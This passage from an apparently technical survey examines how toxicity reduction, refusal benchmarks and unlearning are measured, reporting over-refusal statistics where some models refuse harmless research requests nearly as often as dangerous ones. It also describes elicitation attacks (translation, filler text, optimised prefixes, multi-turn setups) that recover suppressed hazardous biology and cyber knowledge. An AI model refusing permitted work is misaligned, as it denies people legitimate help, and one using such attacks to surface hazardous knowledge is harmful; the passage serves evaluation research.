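It produced little of it. Under Detoxify, DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 0.545 to 0.210. Changing the 256 neurons that best matched the probe lowered it only to 0.465, so they account for

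(0.545 − 0.465) / (0.545 − 0.210) ≈ 24%

of the effect. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. With a stricter definition, which admitted only neurons that clearly promoted toxic words, the shares ranged from 0.4% to 19.7%.

Most of the effect came from small shifts spread over all the MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons in each model moved the activations away from the toxic direction, while the rest moved them towards it, with a net reduction in toxicity. Some of the neurons that helped had values pointing away from the toxic direction and became more active. Yang and colleagues then repeated their test with every neuron whose shift had reduced toxicity. This lowered the toxicity score further than DPO had in GPT-2 and Mistral, and reproduced about 94% of the drop in Gemma and 85% in Llama. The test could lower the score further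 than DPO because it left out the neurons that had shifted the other way.

Duan and colleagues also found that a small set of toxic neurons matters less than the first account implied. When they switched off the 500 most toxic neurons, toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. They attribute this to the fact that a neuron that promotes harmless words when its activation is positive can promote toxic ones when it is negative. A model can therefore produce toxic words by combining neurons that any search for toxic neurons would miss.

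These later studies revise the explanation of how DPO avoids toxic text, but they don't overturn the finding that the toxic components remain. Yang and colleagues again found that the neurons' values had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 before and after DPO in all four models. If anything, the revised explanation suggests that toxicity is harder to remove, because it isn't confined to a few neurons that a developer could delete, and deleting the obvious ones does little when so many others contribute.

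Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without training the model, by slightly shifting the activations of selected neurons while it runs. At one setting, this method had a toxicity score of 0.203 on GPT-2, compared with 0.210 for DPO, and it matched DPO on Llama and did better on Gemma and Mistral. Its text overlapped somewhat less with the Wikipedia passages used to check quality. The method left the original weights unchanged, so it had removed nothing from the model, yet its toxicity scores were as good as DPO's or better.

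### What removing toxicity would mean

Duan and colleagues tried to delete toxicity from the weights with a method they call GLOSS. They ran a model on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and, at each layer, extracted the main directions in which the activations differed. They kept the directions whose most strongly promoted words often appeared on a list of bad words, and combined these into one subspace, a set of directions shared by all the layers. They then edited the output weights W of each MLP block:

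W_clean = (I − P) W,

where I leaves a vector unchanged and P extracts the part of it that lies in the toxic subspace. After the edit, an MLP block can no longer add anything in those directions.

GLOSS lowered the toxicity score of Qwen3-8B from 0.452 to 0.253. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left the score at 0.462, so the choice of directions mattered. GLOSS permanently changes the weights in a way aimed at toxic content, which brings it closer to removal than DPO is, but over half of the original toxicity score remained. Self-Examination, which has a language model check the response and leaves the weights unchanged, scored 0.243 on the same model, so the toxicity score does little to distinguish the two methods. Showing that GLOSS removes something that Self-Examination only blocks would require a different kind of measurement.

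A model from which a hazardous fact has been successfully removed should resemble one that never learned it. By the same standard, a model from which toxicity has been removed should resemble one trained on a corpus with no toxic text. Such a model would be of little use to a content moderator, who needs it to recognise abuse, or to the translator of a novel whose characters insult each other. It might also be worse at declining abusive requests, because it would have trouble recognising them.

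Recognising toxic text and producing it are hard to separate. If a model can identify the more insulting of two sentences, someone can have it write a hundred sentences and pick the most insulting. Many insults also consist entirely of ordinary words, so a model that can recognise contempt and write English has most of what it needs to produce them. Toxicity is therefore a poor candidate for removal in the strict sense. A developer can more sensibly aim to make a model rarely write toxic text unasked, and to make the tendency to write it hard to restore. The challenge prompts measure how often the model writes toxic text unasked, and the experiment with the seven keys roughly tests how hard the tendency is to restore.

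### What a refusal rate counts

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The main difficulty in measuring it is deciding what counts as a refusal. Some testers search the beginning of a response for stock refusal phrases, and others have language models judge the response. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used both approaches to study how models respond to requests for help with biological research. The judges sorted each response into full compliance, partial compliance with caveats, indirect refusal, direct refusal or no real response. On a sample of 150 prompts, the judges and a phrase search agreed 97% of the time about whether the model had refused.

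Refusals are therefore fairly easy to count. But a model that could have answered gets the same score for refusing as one that could not, as with the two models that both replied "I don't know" about the World Health Organization. Weidener and colleagues labelled refusals by the reason given, separating claims of inability from appeals to safety policy. The stated reason doesn't show whether the model could have answered, because a developer can train a model to say it doesn't know as easily as to cite a policy.

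A refusal may come from a content filter rather than the model. As a check, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, each with an explicitly harmful aim and no protective or medical purpose. They sent each request five times to each of four Anthropic models, and all 300 attempts ended in refusal. Every refusal came from content filtering in the service they used to access the models. The result accurately describes the service but doesn't test the models' weights, because the researchers never saw what the models would have written.

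### Refusing often and refusing well

RefusalBench has 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in a group ask for the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a given target, and differ mainly in how dangerous the target is. The benign version involves a human protein. The borderline version involves a protein from an organism that requires high-level containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority pathogen. The dual-use version involves a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. This design lets researchers see whether a model refuses because of the biological risk or the type of task.

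Weidener and colleagues, who work at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models in May 2026 and ran each prompt five times. To measure how well a model separates the dangerous targets from the harmless ones, they used Youden's J, a statistic for judging any yes-or-no test:

J = (share of dual-use prompts refused) − (share of benign prompts refused).

If a model refuses eight of ten dual-use prompts and one of ten benign ones, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. If it refuses all twenty, J is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as if it had refused none. A negative J means the model refuses a higher share of benign prompts than of dual-use ones.

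The table gives the results for seven of the models, in order of overall refusal rate. (Weidener and colleagues define the refusal rate in two ways. Their published rates count direct and indirect refusals.)

| Model | Refused overall | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
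| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.671 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.004 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of all 19 models, but it refused harmless requests nearly as often as dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J. The three Claude Opus versions tested show the same problem over time. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, while Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the prompts, 21 of them benign. Opus 4.7 could not improve on the dual-use prompts because the earlier versions already refused them all. Anyone who treated a higher refusal rate as a sign of safety would have counted this change as progress.

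J depends on a disputable judgement about which requests a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research setting, and a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin might lead to a treatment, so a model that helps may be acting correctly even though J counts its answer as a miss. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only independent experts could say which of these refusals were warranted. They also calculated J with the 15 clearly harmful requests in place of the dual-use prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rose from 0.132 to 0.922, which suggests that it recognises openly harmful requests but will help with research on dangerous organisms. Kimi K2.6 still scored only 0.085 and Grok 4.20 again ranked first, so refusal rates misrank these two models whichever set of prompts is used.

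Both measures also group together all responses that aren't refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview partly complied with 64% of the dual-use prompts, and nine of the 18 frontier models tested had low refusal rates and substantial partial compliance. Some partly compliant responses may contain a full procedure with a warning, while others may contain only harmless background. Weidener and colleagues did not assess how useful the content was, leaving that to a later study.

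### Refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones

Hasan and Biswas examined refusals on a larger scale in 21 models with publicly available weights, collecting over seven million responses to four existing benchmarks. For each model, they measured over-refusal, which is the share of harmless prompts it refuses, and harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful prompts to which it gives an unsafe response.

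A single refusal rate would hide large differences between these models. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts built mainly to test over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of the harmless prompts but gave unsafe responses to 29.7% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe responses to 0.3% of the harmful ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of the harmless prompts and responding unsafely to 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%. Some of the unnecessary refusals were plainly reactions to single words. For example, Llama-2 declined to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, saying it could not help harm a living being.

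Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, and Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no indication of its vulnerability to harmful requests. That claim is too strong for a sample of 21 models. A simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible. Frequent refusal does not guarantee safe behaviour, though, as models such as Airavata show.

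Harmful compliance is also much harder to measure than refusal. Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. Across models, the judges' over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990, but their harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They disagreed mostly about responses that gave indirect help or came with disclaimers. One of the researchers checked 50 reported disagreements and sided with one judge in 47 and the other in 41. Those counts total 88, which is impossible if the judges gave different labels in all 50 cases, so the check does not settle which judge to trust.

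### Conduct and capability

Toxicity scores and refusal rates measure a model's conduct, which is what it does when given a particular set of prompts. They don't measure its capability, which is what it could do if someone found the right way to elicit it. RefusalBench and the audit by Hasan and Biswas both give good evidence that models can refuse the wrong requests, but neither was designed to detect whether a model retains a dangerous capability behind its refusals. A model could score a J of 1 whether it had expert knowledge of every pathogen in the benchmark or knew nothing about them.

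To find evidence of hidden capability, researchers have to compare the same weights, or nearly the same weights, under different conditions. RefusalBench includes one small comparison of this kind. In the main test, Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1% of the prompts. Weidener and colleagues then retested them on 36 of the prompts with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. The models' refusal rates varied by 27 to 87 percentage points across these system prompts, mainly because the models refused far more often under one that told them to decline if in doubt. Their weights had not changed, so the additional refusals cannot have reflected a loss of ability.

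This comparison shows that refusals can appear while the underlying ability stays the same, but it doesn't show how much ability there was. The judges recorded whether a response addressed the task and did not check whether the proposed protein would work. To find out what a refusing model can do, a tester has to get past the refusal and score the answers for correctness. The recovery tests on the refusal-trained WMDP model did both, and they are much better evidence of hidden knowledge than any refusal rate.

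Scores of conduct are still valid for their original purpose. A company that runs a chat service needs to know how often its customers will see abuse, and a toxicity score measures this if the prompts resemble what customers write. The DPO training in GPT-2 was meant to make toxic text less likely while keeping the model's other abilities, and it did. Weidener and colleagues make a similar point about the filtered refusals. A biologist who uses the service will encounter them at the measured rate whether they come from the model or from a filter in front of it, so that rate is the useful figure for someone choosing a model.

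Covering the whole service makes the score a better description of what users encounter, since filters and system prompts protect them too. But the score no longer describes this once users can change the conditions under which the developer measured it. For example, anyone with the weights of the DPO-trained GPT-2 can edit the seven keys and raise its toxicity score again.

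## Rewording the question and adversarial elicitation

A user who can't edit a model's weights can still change the prompt. Elicitation is a deliberate attempt to draw out a model's knowledge or abilities, and its simplest forms change only the wording of a question. An unlearned model still has the knowledge if it fails a question in the benchmark's wording but answers it in another wording that doesn't supply the answer. Researchers have tested this with prompts ranging from simple paraphrases to long texts that a program optimises against a particular model.

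### Paraphrases, translations and worked examples

Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and LLMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used a form of LLMU that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. They then asked the WMDP questions again in other forms that didn't reveal the answers, such as in plainer words, as a poem, in another language, or after five answered questions on a different subject.

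Translation raised the accuracy of the Llama model unlearned with LLMU more than tenfold, from 3.0% to 37.4% on biology and from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity. The starting figures are far below the 25% expected from guessing because Doshi and Cooper Stickland counted a question as wrong whenever the model gave none of the four letters. They had also chosen most of their unlearned models partly for scoring below 20%, which favours models that often fail to answer.

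They also reported accuracy on only the questions each model answered, which allows a simple calculation:

share answered = accuracy on all questions / accuracy on answered questions.

For biology, this gives an answer rate of 3.0/59.4, or about 5%, before translation and 37.4/48.6, or about 77%, after it. The model answered about fifteen times as many questions after translation but got a smaller share of them right, so the tenfold gain mostly reflects how often it answered. The 37.4% is still good evidence of retained knowledge, since it is well above 25% even with every unanswered question marked wrong. The 17.8% for cybersecurity is not good evidence by itself, but the model got 46.8% of the cybersecurity questions it answered right, about the same as the original model's 46.6% on the whole set.

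With RMU, by contrast, rewording made the model answer but recovered little knowledge, if any. The most effective rewording raised the Zephyr model's biology accuracy from 14.6% to 29.3%. The model then answered about 91% of the questions but got only 32.1% of those right, close to its usual score when a tester just compares the probabilities of the four answer letters.

### Eight methods compared

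Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, more directly separated what a model answers from what it knows. They scored models on WMDP's biology questions in two ways: by the model's written answer and by which of the four answer letters it gave the highest probability. The second score can detect knowledge that a refusal or a nonsensical answer hides. They also trained probes on some of the models. Their experiments covered eight unlearning methods and three model families.

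The two scores were strongly correlated, so Jang and colleagues found little sign that the format of the models' answers was hiding knowledge. The RMU version of Zephyr, for example, answered only 37% of the plain questions with a letter. Its letter probabilities were right for 38.9% of the questions it answered with a letter. For the rest, they were right 25.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. One explanation is that RMU failed to disrupt the model on some questions. On the questions where it did disrupt the model, the letter probabilities contained no further knowledge.

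Across 18 rewordings, this model's accuracy, measured by the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, stayed between 26.2% and 34.2%. Accuracy was similarly stable for models trained with TAR, a method designed to make unlearning resist later tampering, and one of them stayed between 27.6% and 31.0%.

ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) was much easier to bypass. It trains a model to match an altered version of its own predictions, in which words that indicate expertise in the target subject are less probable. The ELM version of Zephyr scored about 30% on the plain questions but 57.3% when the researchers put meaningless Hindi text before each question. The original model scored 66.5%. English and Latin filler raised accuracy to only about 40%. The Hindi filler also raised the scores of three other ELM models, to between 47% and 59%. Since the filler contained no biology, the additional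 correct answers must have come from the models' own knowledge.

(Jang and colleagues say that the ELM model answered over 90% of the plain questions in the right format, but their other figures imply about 60%. The scores based on letter probabilities don't depend on this.)

The researchers also checked general ability with tinyMMLU, a selection of 100 MMLU questions. RMU and two other methods left it close to the original level. TAR and three others reduced it, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of ability might explain part of those four methods' resistance.

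RMU and TAR have been described as robustly removing knowledge. This is wrong for RMU, because the public Zephyr model recovers the knowledge after a little fine-tuning. The weights still held the knowledge, but the prompts had failed to elicit it.

### Questions that touch two subjects

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, limited themselves to mild changes. They allowed only coherent questions on the benchmark's subject and in its original language, with no optimisation or access to the weights. They also surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024. In 82% of these, researchers tested the model with one set of questions on what it should forget and another on what it should keep. The two sets usually cover separate subjects, so a method can score well by disrupting the model whenever the forbidden subject appears.

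To expose this, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with a term common in the forget set. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in a benchmark called BLUR. In one example, the name of a viral protein replaces a wrong answer to an algebra question. Such changes cut the MMLU accuracy of an RMU model from 61.0% to 49.7%. The accuracy of models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB changed by less than two points.

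A model that had never learned virology shouldn't do worse at algebra because of one unfamiliar term. The drop therefore suggests that RMU makes the model react to signs of the subject, which points to suppression. The drop doesn't show how much virology the model still knows, and the stable scores of the other methods don't show that they removed anything.

BLUR also joins a question on the forgotten subject to an unrelated one. One prompt, for example, asks about an experiment with norovirus and then about Euler's theorem in number theory. Hu and colleagues measured how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question reappeared in the unlearned model's response. With gradient ascent on the WMDP material, this overlap was 0.234 when they asked the harmless question alone and 0.056 when they joined it to a hazardous one. For a model meant to forget the Harry Potter books, the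 overlap fell from 0.311 to 0.142.

These drops probably overstate the damage. The original model might also answer the harmless half more briefly when asked two questions at once, but Hu and colleagues give no overlap score for it on the joined questions. They also didn't score whether the forgotten half came back, so the joined questions measure only harm to knowledge the model should keep.

### Optimised and multi-turn elicitation

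Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, used much stronger elicitation in WMDP++, an extension of WMDP released in August 2026. One technique adjusts a text placed before the questions until the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's. The other two place the question at the end of a conversation, after either invented exchanges or a gradual approach to the subject. They measure robustness by the highest accuracy that any of the three techniques achieves.

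They also added boundary questions, which are safe questions on subjects close to the hazardous ones. These are meant to detect damage to related subjects, which an MMLU average can hide. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B, with two Zephyr models for comparison.

| Model | Plain WMDP questions | Strongest elicitation | MMLU | Boundary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69.1% | not reported | 60.1% | 100% |
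| Llama, RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama, ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| Llama, NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| Zephyr, ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |

On the plain questions, RMU and SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) score almost the same on Llama, at 25.0% and 26.1%. Under the strongest elicitation, they score 28.1% and 60.1%. SimNPO's 60.1% came from using the same optimised text for every question. With that text, the model answered about 430 more questions correctly, far more than one fixed text could have supplied answers for. Diamant and colleagues built the text using some of the benchmark's questions, which may have raised the score a little.

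They conclude that RMU's erasure on Llama is robust, but the other columns give reason to doubt this. The same model's accuracy fell from 60% to 40% on MMLU and from 100% to 26% on the safe boundary questions, which is about the level of guessing. Its resistance may therefore partly reflect a general inability to answer biology questions. In the more extreme cybersecurity results, the RMU version of Llama scored 26.6% both on the plain questions and under the strongest elicitation, but it also scored 23.0% on MMLU and 25% on the boundary questions. Since it was guessing at everything, its resistance can't show whether it still had knowledge of hacking.

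General damage explains only part of RMU's resistance to elicitation. The SimNPO model scored even lower than the RMU model on MMLU and did nearly as badly on the boundary questions, yet elicitation raised its WMDP accuracy by 34 points. RMU seems unusually hard to overcome with prompts, even when the model still works. The RMU version of Zephyr lost only about one point on MMLU and still resisted fairly well. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, another RMU version of Llama scored 56% on tinyMMLU, and no rewording took its biology accuracy above 28.3%.

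### Safe knowledge can be suppressed too

The boundary questions also give an output-level score, so a low score may mean that the model is suppressing harmless knowledge, not that unlearning destroyed it. The ELM version of Zephyr scored 28% on the biology boundary questions when Diamant and colleagues asked them directly, and 93% when the prompt included other boundary questions with their answers.

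Part of that gain may be due to the questions themselves. GPT-5.2 wrote all 100 in each domain, and a human expert checked only the cybersecurity ones. The original Llama answered every biology boundary question correctly, although the questions were meant to be at doctoral level and it scored only 75% on MMLU's high school and college biology. The questions may be easier than intended, or the right options may share a telltale feature, such as length, that the worked examples could have revealed.

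The WMDP questions provide better evidence. When Diamant and colleagues first gave the same ELM model ordinary biology questions with their answers, its WMDP biology accuracy rose from 26.6% to 55.8%. That is slightly above the 54.1% listed as its result under the strongest elicitation, because they left worked examples out of that measure. They also left out the plain questions, so the SimNPO version of Zephyr has a "strongest" score of 41.4% although it got 45.6% with no elicitation. A measure of the highest accuracy that prompting can draw from a model should include every prompt the researchers tried.

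Worked examples had the opposite effect on most of the other models. Several fell to 24.7% accuracy on the WMDP questions and exactly 25% on the boundary questions. A model that always chose the same letter would get scores like these, so the examples probably stopped the models from answering properly. Their low scores are not evidence that the knowledge was gone.

A common objection to tests that reword questions is that every language model is sensitive to wording. Thaker and colleagues reply that unlearning can make a model more sensitive than it was. In this experiment it clearly did. The same worked examples left the original Llama's WMDP accuracy between 67.6% and 70.9%, close to its usual 69.1%.

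### Freely written answers about invented authors

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation on free-form answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TOFU's 200 fictional authors, then made it unlearn two of those authors using four methods: RMU, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The four resulting models scored between 0.765 and 0.999 on TOFU's comparison with a never-trained model, where 1 is best.

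A second language model then rewrote 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles, revising and retrying any prompt that failed. A judge model scored how much of the correct answer each response revealed, and Gupta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a leak. The average leak rate ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model.

Some of the recovered answers are convincing. The AltPO model named the French literary prize that one of the invented authors had won, which would be very hard to guess. The researchers' main example is much weaker, because the SimNPO model correctly said that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which any model might guess from his surname. Gupta and colleagues do not report how often a model never trained on the invented authors would appear to leak, so we don't know how much of the leak rate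 comes from guesses.

The judge also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten responses and disagreed with the judge about three. In one, the model said that an author's parents were an architect and a journalist, and the judge gave it a score of 0.739, although the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Repeated attempts make such errors more serious. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of responses from a model that knows nothing, the chance of at least one false leak in five independent attempts at a question is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

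Nearly plain questions had leak rates between 77.5% and 82.5%, so elaborate prompting explains little of the high rates. Either TOFU's score missed knowledge that ordinary questions can bring out, or the judge was too lenient. Plain translations into seven languages leaked only 2.95% of the time, but this doesn't show that the models had forgotten the authors, because the researchers scored those answers by word overlap and reported no rate for the model before unlearning.

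### What a success or a failure proves

If knowledge has been removed, no method should be able to recover it. A single success can therefore refute a claim of removal, provided the prompt didn't supply the answer and the score is too high to be luck. Diamant and colleagues dropped a fourth elicitation technique because its prompts gave away or hinted at answers. With 1,273 biology questions, a model that only guesses has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the best of 18 rewordings could easily reach 27% by chance. ELM's score rose from about 30% to 57.3%, far more than chance would explain. This refutes the claim that ELM had removed this knowledge, although it doesn't show that every fact survived.

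A failed attempt to elicit knowledge can't prove that the knowledge was removed, because a different prompt might have worked. Diamant and colleagues tested the public RMU version of Zephyr with the kind of optimised text that Łucki and colleagues had developed, and reached 36.4% on biology. Łucki and colleagues had already reached 53.9% on the public model. Anyone who relied on the lower figure would have concluded that much less of the knowledge had survived.

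A failure is still some evidence, and how much depends on how well the technique works in general. Suppose it succeeds on a share s of the models that are hiding knowledge and never appears to succeed on a model without it. After one failure,

new odds of removal = old odds of removal × 1 / (1 − s).

A failure makes the odds ten times higher if s is 0.9, but only about 11% higher if s is 0.1. Researchers can estimate s only by trying the technique on models known to be hiding something.

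Several failures multiply the odds in this way only if the techniques fail independently. Paraphrases and translations of the same question probably don't, since whatever suppresses the answer to one is likely to suppress the answer to the others. The 18 rewordings that failed on RMU may therefore provide little more evidence than one would. Even if no prompt could recover the knowledge, that would show no more than that the model is safe from people who can only write prompts.

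## Probes and other readings of a model's internal states

Anyone with a model's weights can run it on a question and inspect the activations at each layer. The answer may show up there even if it never reaches the output. Researchers studying unlearning mainly use three methods, which differ in how they turn activations into an answer. A linear probe uses a small classifier that the tester trains, the logit lens uses the model's own output stage, and activation patching uses the remaining layers of a second model.

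### Training a probe

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model holds the answers to a set of two-option questions. The tester runs the model on several hundred of them and records h, the list of activations at one layer after the last piece of the question. Next, the tester fits a list of weights w and a number b so that

σ(w · h + b)

is close to 1 when option A is right and close to 0 when option B is. (Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.) The tester then tries the probe on questions it wasn't trained on. If it does well, the activations must differ in some consistent way between questions with different right answers. The model's own weights never change.

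Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, probed a model called "Who's Harry Potter". Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had made it in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text that replaced details specific to the Harry Potter books with generic ones. They measured success with a "Familiarity" score, GPT-4's rating of how much knowledge of the series a model's continuations revealed. The unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

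Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 1,239 trivia questions about the books. Each had an easy version with an implausible wrong option and a hard version with a more plausible one. They trained a probe on each layer of both models. On the easy questions, the probes were about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and clearly more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, the probes did slightly worse on the unlearned model but still beat the original model's answers.

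They also used contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction in the activations that scores contrasting answers consistently. The search needs no labels, though they used labels afterwards to decide which end of the direction corresponded to correct answers. On the easy questions, it worked about equally well on both models, though accuracy dropped sharply at some layers of the unlearned model. On the hard questions, it barely matched the accuracy of the models' own answers.

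The finding that this model kept its knowledge is convincing mostly because the trivia questions alone were enough to expose it. When Lynch and colleagues asked the model those questions directly, it did almost as well as the original on two-option questions and better on short-answer ones. A high Familiarity score requires a model to write terms from the books, which Eldan and Russinovich had trained this one not to do. Probes are more useful for a model that fails every question a tester can think of, but the tester then has no correct answers to confirm the probe's reading.

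### How a probe can invent knowledge

A probe that is more accurate than the model's own answers may have found knowledge that the model doesn't use. It may also have learned the task itself from the labelled questions. The same names recur throughout Harry Potter trivia, and the wrong options in the easy version were less closely related to the books. A probe could learn to prefer whichever option sounds more like a fantasy novel, and would then score well even on a model that was never trained on the books.

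Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and trained probes to read each word's part of speech from its activations. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. ELMo could not have learned these made-up tags, so the probe had to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

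selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A larger probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the larger one could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on parts of speech fell by only 0.1 points and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

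*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. However, *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the researchers probed a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the activations, so selectivity doesn't isolate what the probe contributes.

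The control task is also a poor fit for trivia. It works for parts of speech because the same words appear in the training and test text, so a probe can reuse memorised tags. A trivia question usually appears only once, so if a tester assigned random answers, any probe would get about half of the unseen questions right. Its selectivity would then look excellent even if it relied entirely on how the options sounded.

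For unlearning, a better control is to train the same probe on a model that was never trained on the books. Lynch and colleagues did not have one. Suppose a probe scored 85% on both the original and the unlearned model. If it scored 55% on the never-trained model, most of its success on the other two would reflect knowledge of the books, but if it scored 80%, very little would. Lynch and colleagues' comparison with the original model shows that unlearning changed the probe results only slightly, but not how much of the accuracy came from the books.

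### The logit lens

The logit lens avoids this problem because the tester doesn't train anything. A language model ends by multiplying its final activations by an output matrix W, which gives every word or piece of a word a score, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The lens applies the same step to the activations h at an earlier layer l:

p_l = softmax(W h_l),

where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Each layer adds its contribution to a running total, so activations from the middle of the model are often close enough to the final format for this to give sensible words. By repeating the step at every layer, a tester can watch an answer become more or less probable as the model processes the prompt.

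Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the lens to look for facts they had tried to delete from GPT-J, an open language model. They deleted one fact at a time with ROME and MEMIT, two editing methods that rewrite selected weight matrices to change a model's answer to a prompt. In one illustration, the deleted answer, "Spain", is among the most probable words at some middle layers but is no longer among them by the last layer.

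An attack counted as successful if the right answer was among 20 candidates, since someone trying to get into an account can often make several guesses. One attack collected the most probable words at selected layers, and another collected the words whose probability changed most from one layer to the next. A third rephrased the prompt and sampled the model's answers, without looking inside the model. The table shows how often each attack recovered the answer after an edit with ROME, across 587 facts that GPT-J had originally gotten right.

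| Aim of the edit | Most probable words at selected layers | Largest changes between layers | Rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model give a meaningless reply | 36.8% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Make the right answer improbable | 22.2% | 25.4% | 22.8% |
| Keep the answer out of the top words at several layers | 4.4% | 20.3% | 27.8% |
| Spread probability over many words at several layers | 1.7% | 2.4% | 27.9% |

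Results were worse in other settings. When the researchers used MEMIT to train the model to give a meaningless reply to a second set of questions, the first attack recovered 89% of the answers.

If a prompt asks for a country, an attack allowed 20 guesses may well find the right one just by listing probable words, even if the model never learned the fact. Patil and colleagues do not report how often this would happen. Their attack based on changes between layers still recovered 18% of the answers with a single guess, which is more persuasive because it is harder to explain by guessing likely countries.

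The last row of the table is the best evidence here about the lens itself. For that edit, the researchers trained the model against what the lens measures, and both lens attacks almost stopped working. Rephrased prompts still recovered 27.9% of the answers, about as many as after the simplest edit, so the model had kept many of the facts even though the lens could no longer detect them. A developer who optimises a model against one internal reading can therefore make that reading useless as evidence of removal, as with a benchmark score.

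### Comparing whole representations

Probes and the lens each test for a particular answer. Another approach is to compare how two networks represent the same material overall. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) did this with image classifiers. They took a network trained to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, applied several unlearning methods to 100 of the classes, and compared the resulting networks with one retrained on the other 900.

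Their measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which records how similar each network's internal features are for every pair of pictures, then compares the two networks' tables of similarities. Several of the methods came close to the retrained network in accuracy, but by CKA every unlearned network was closer to the original than to the retrained one. Three methods, including gradient ascent, produced features that resembled neither, because the methods had badly damaged the network's ability to tell classes apart.

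To see why the others stayed so close to the original, Kim and colleagues applied the same methods but let only the last layer change. The features and accuracy were similar to those from changing the whole network. They concluded that the methods mostly alter the last layer, much as in the example of deleting only the output for the digit 9.

The last-layer result is better evidence of suppression than the CKA comparison. An unlearned network starts from the original's weights, while a retrained network starts from random ones, so the unlearned network might stay closer to the original even if the method had removed exactly the right 100 classes. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) also found that CKA was the worst of 20 measures at distinguishing language models trained on a forget set from those that were not.

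### Activation patching and the Unlearning Depth Score

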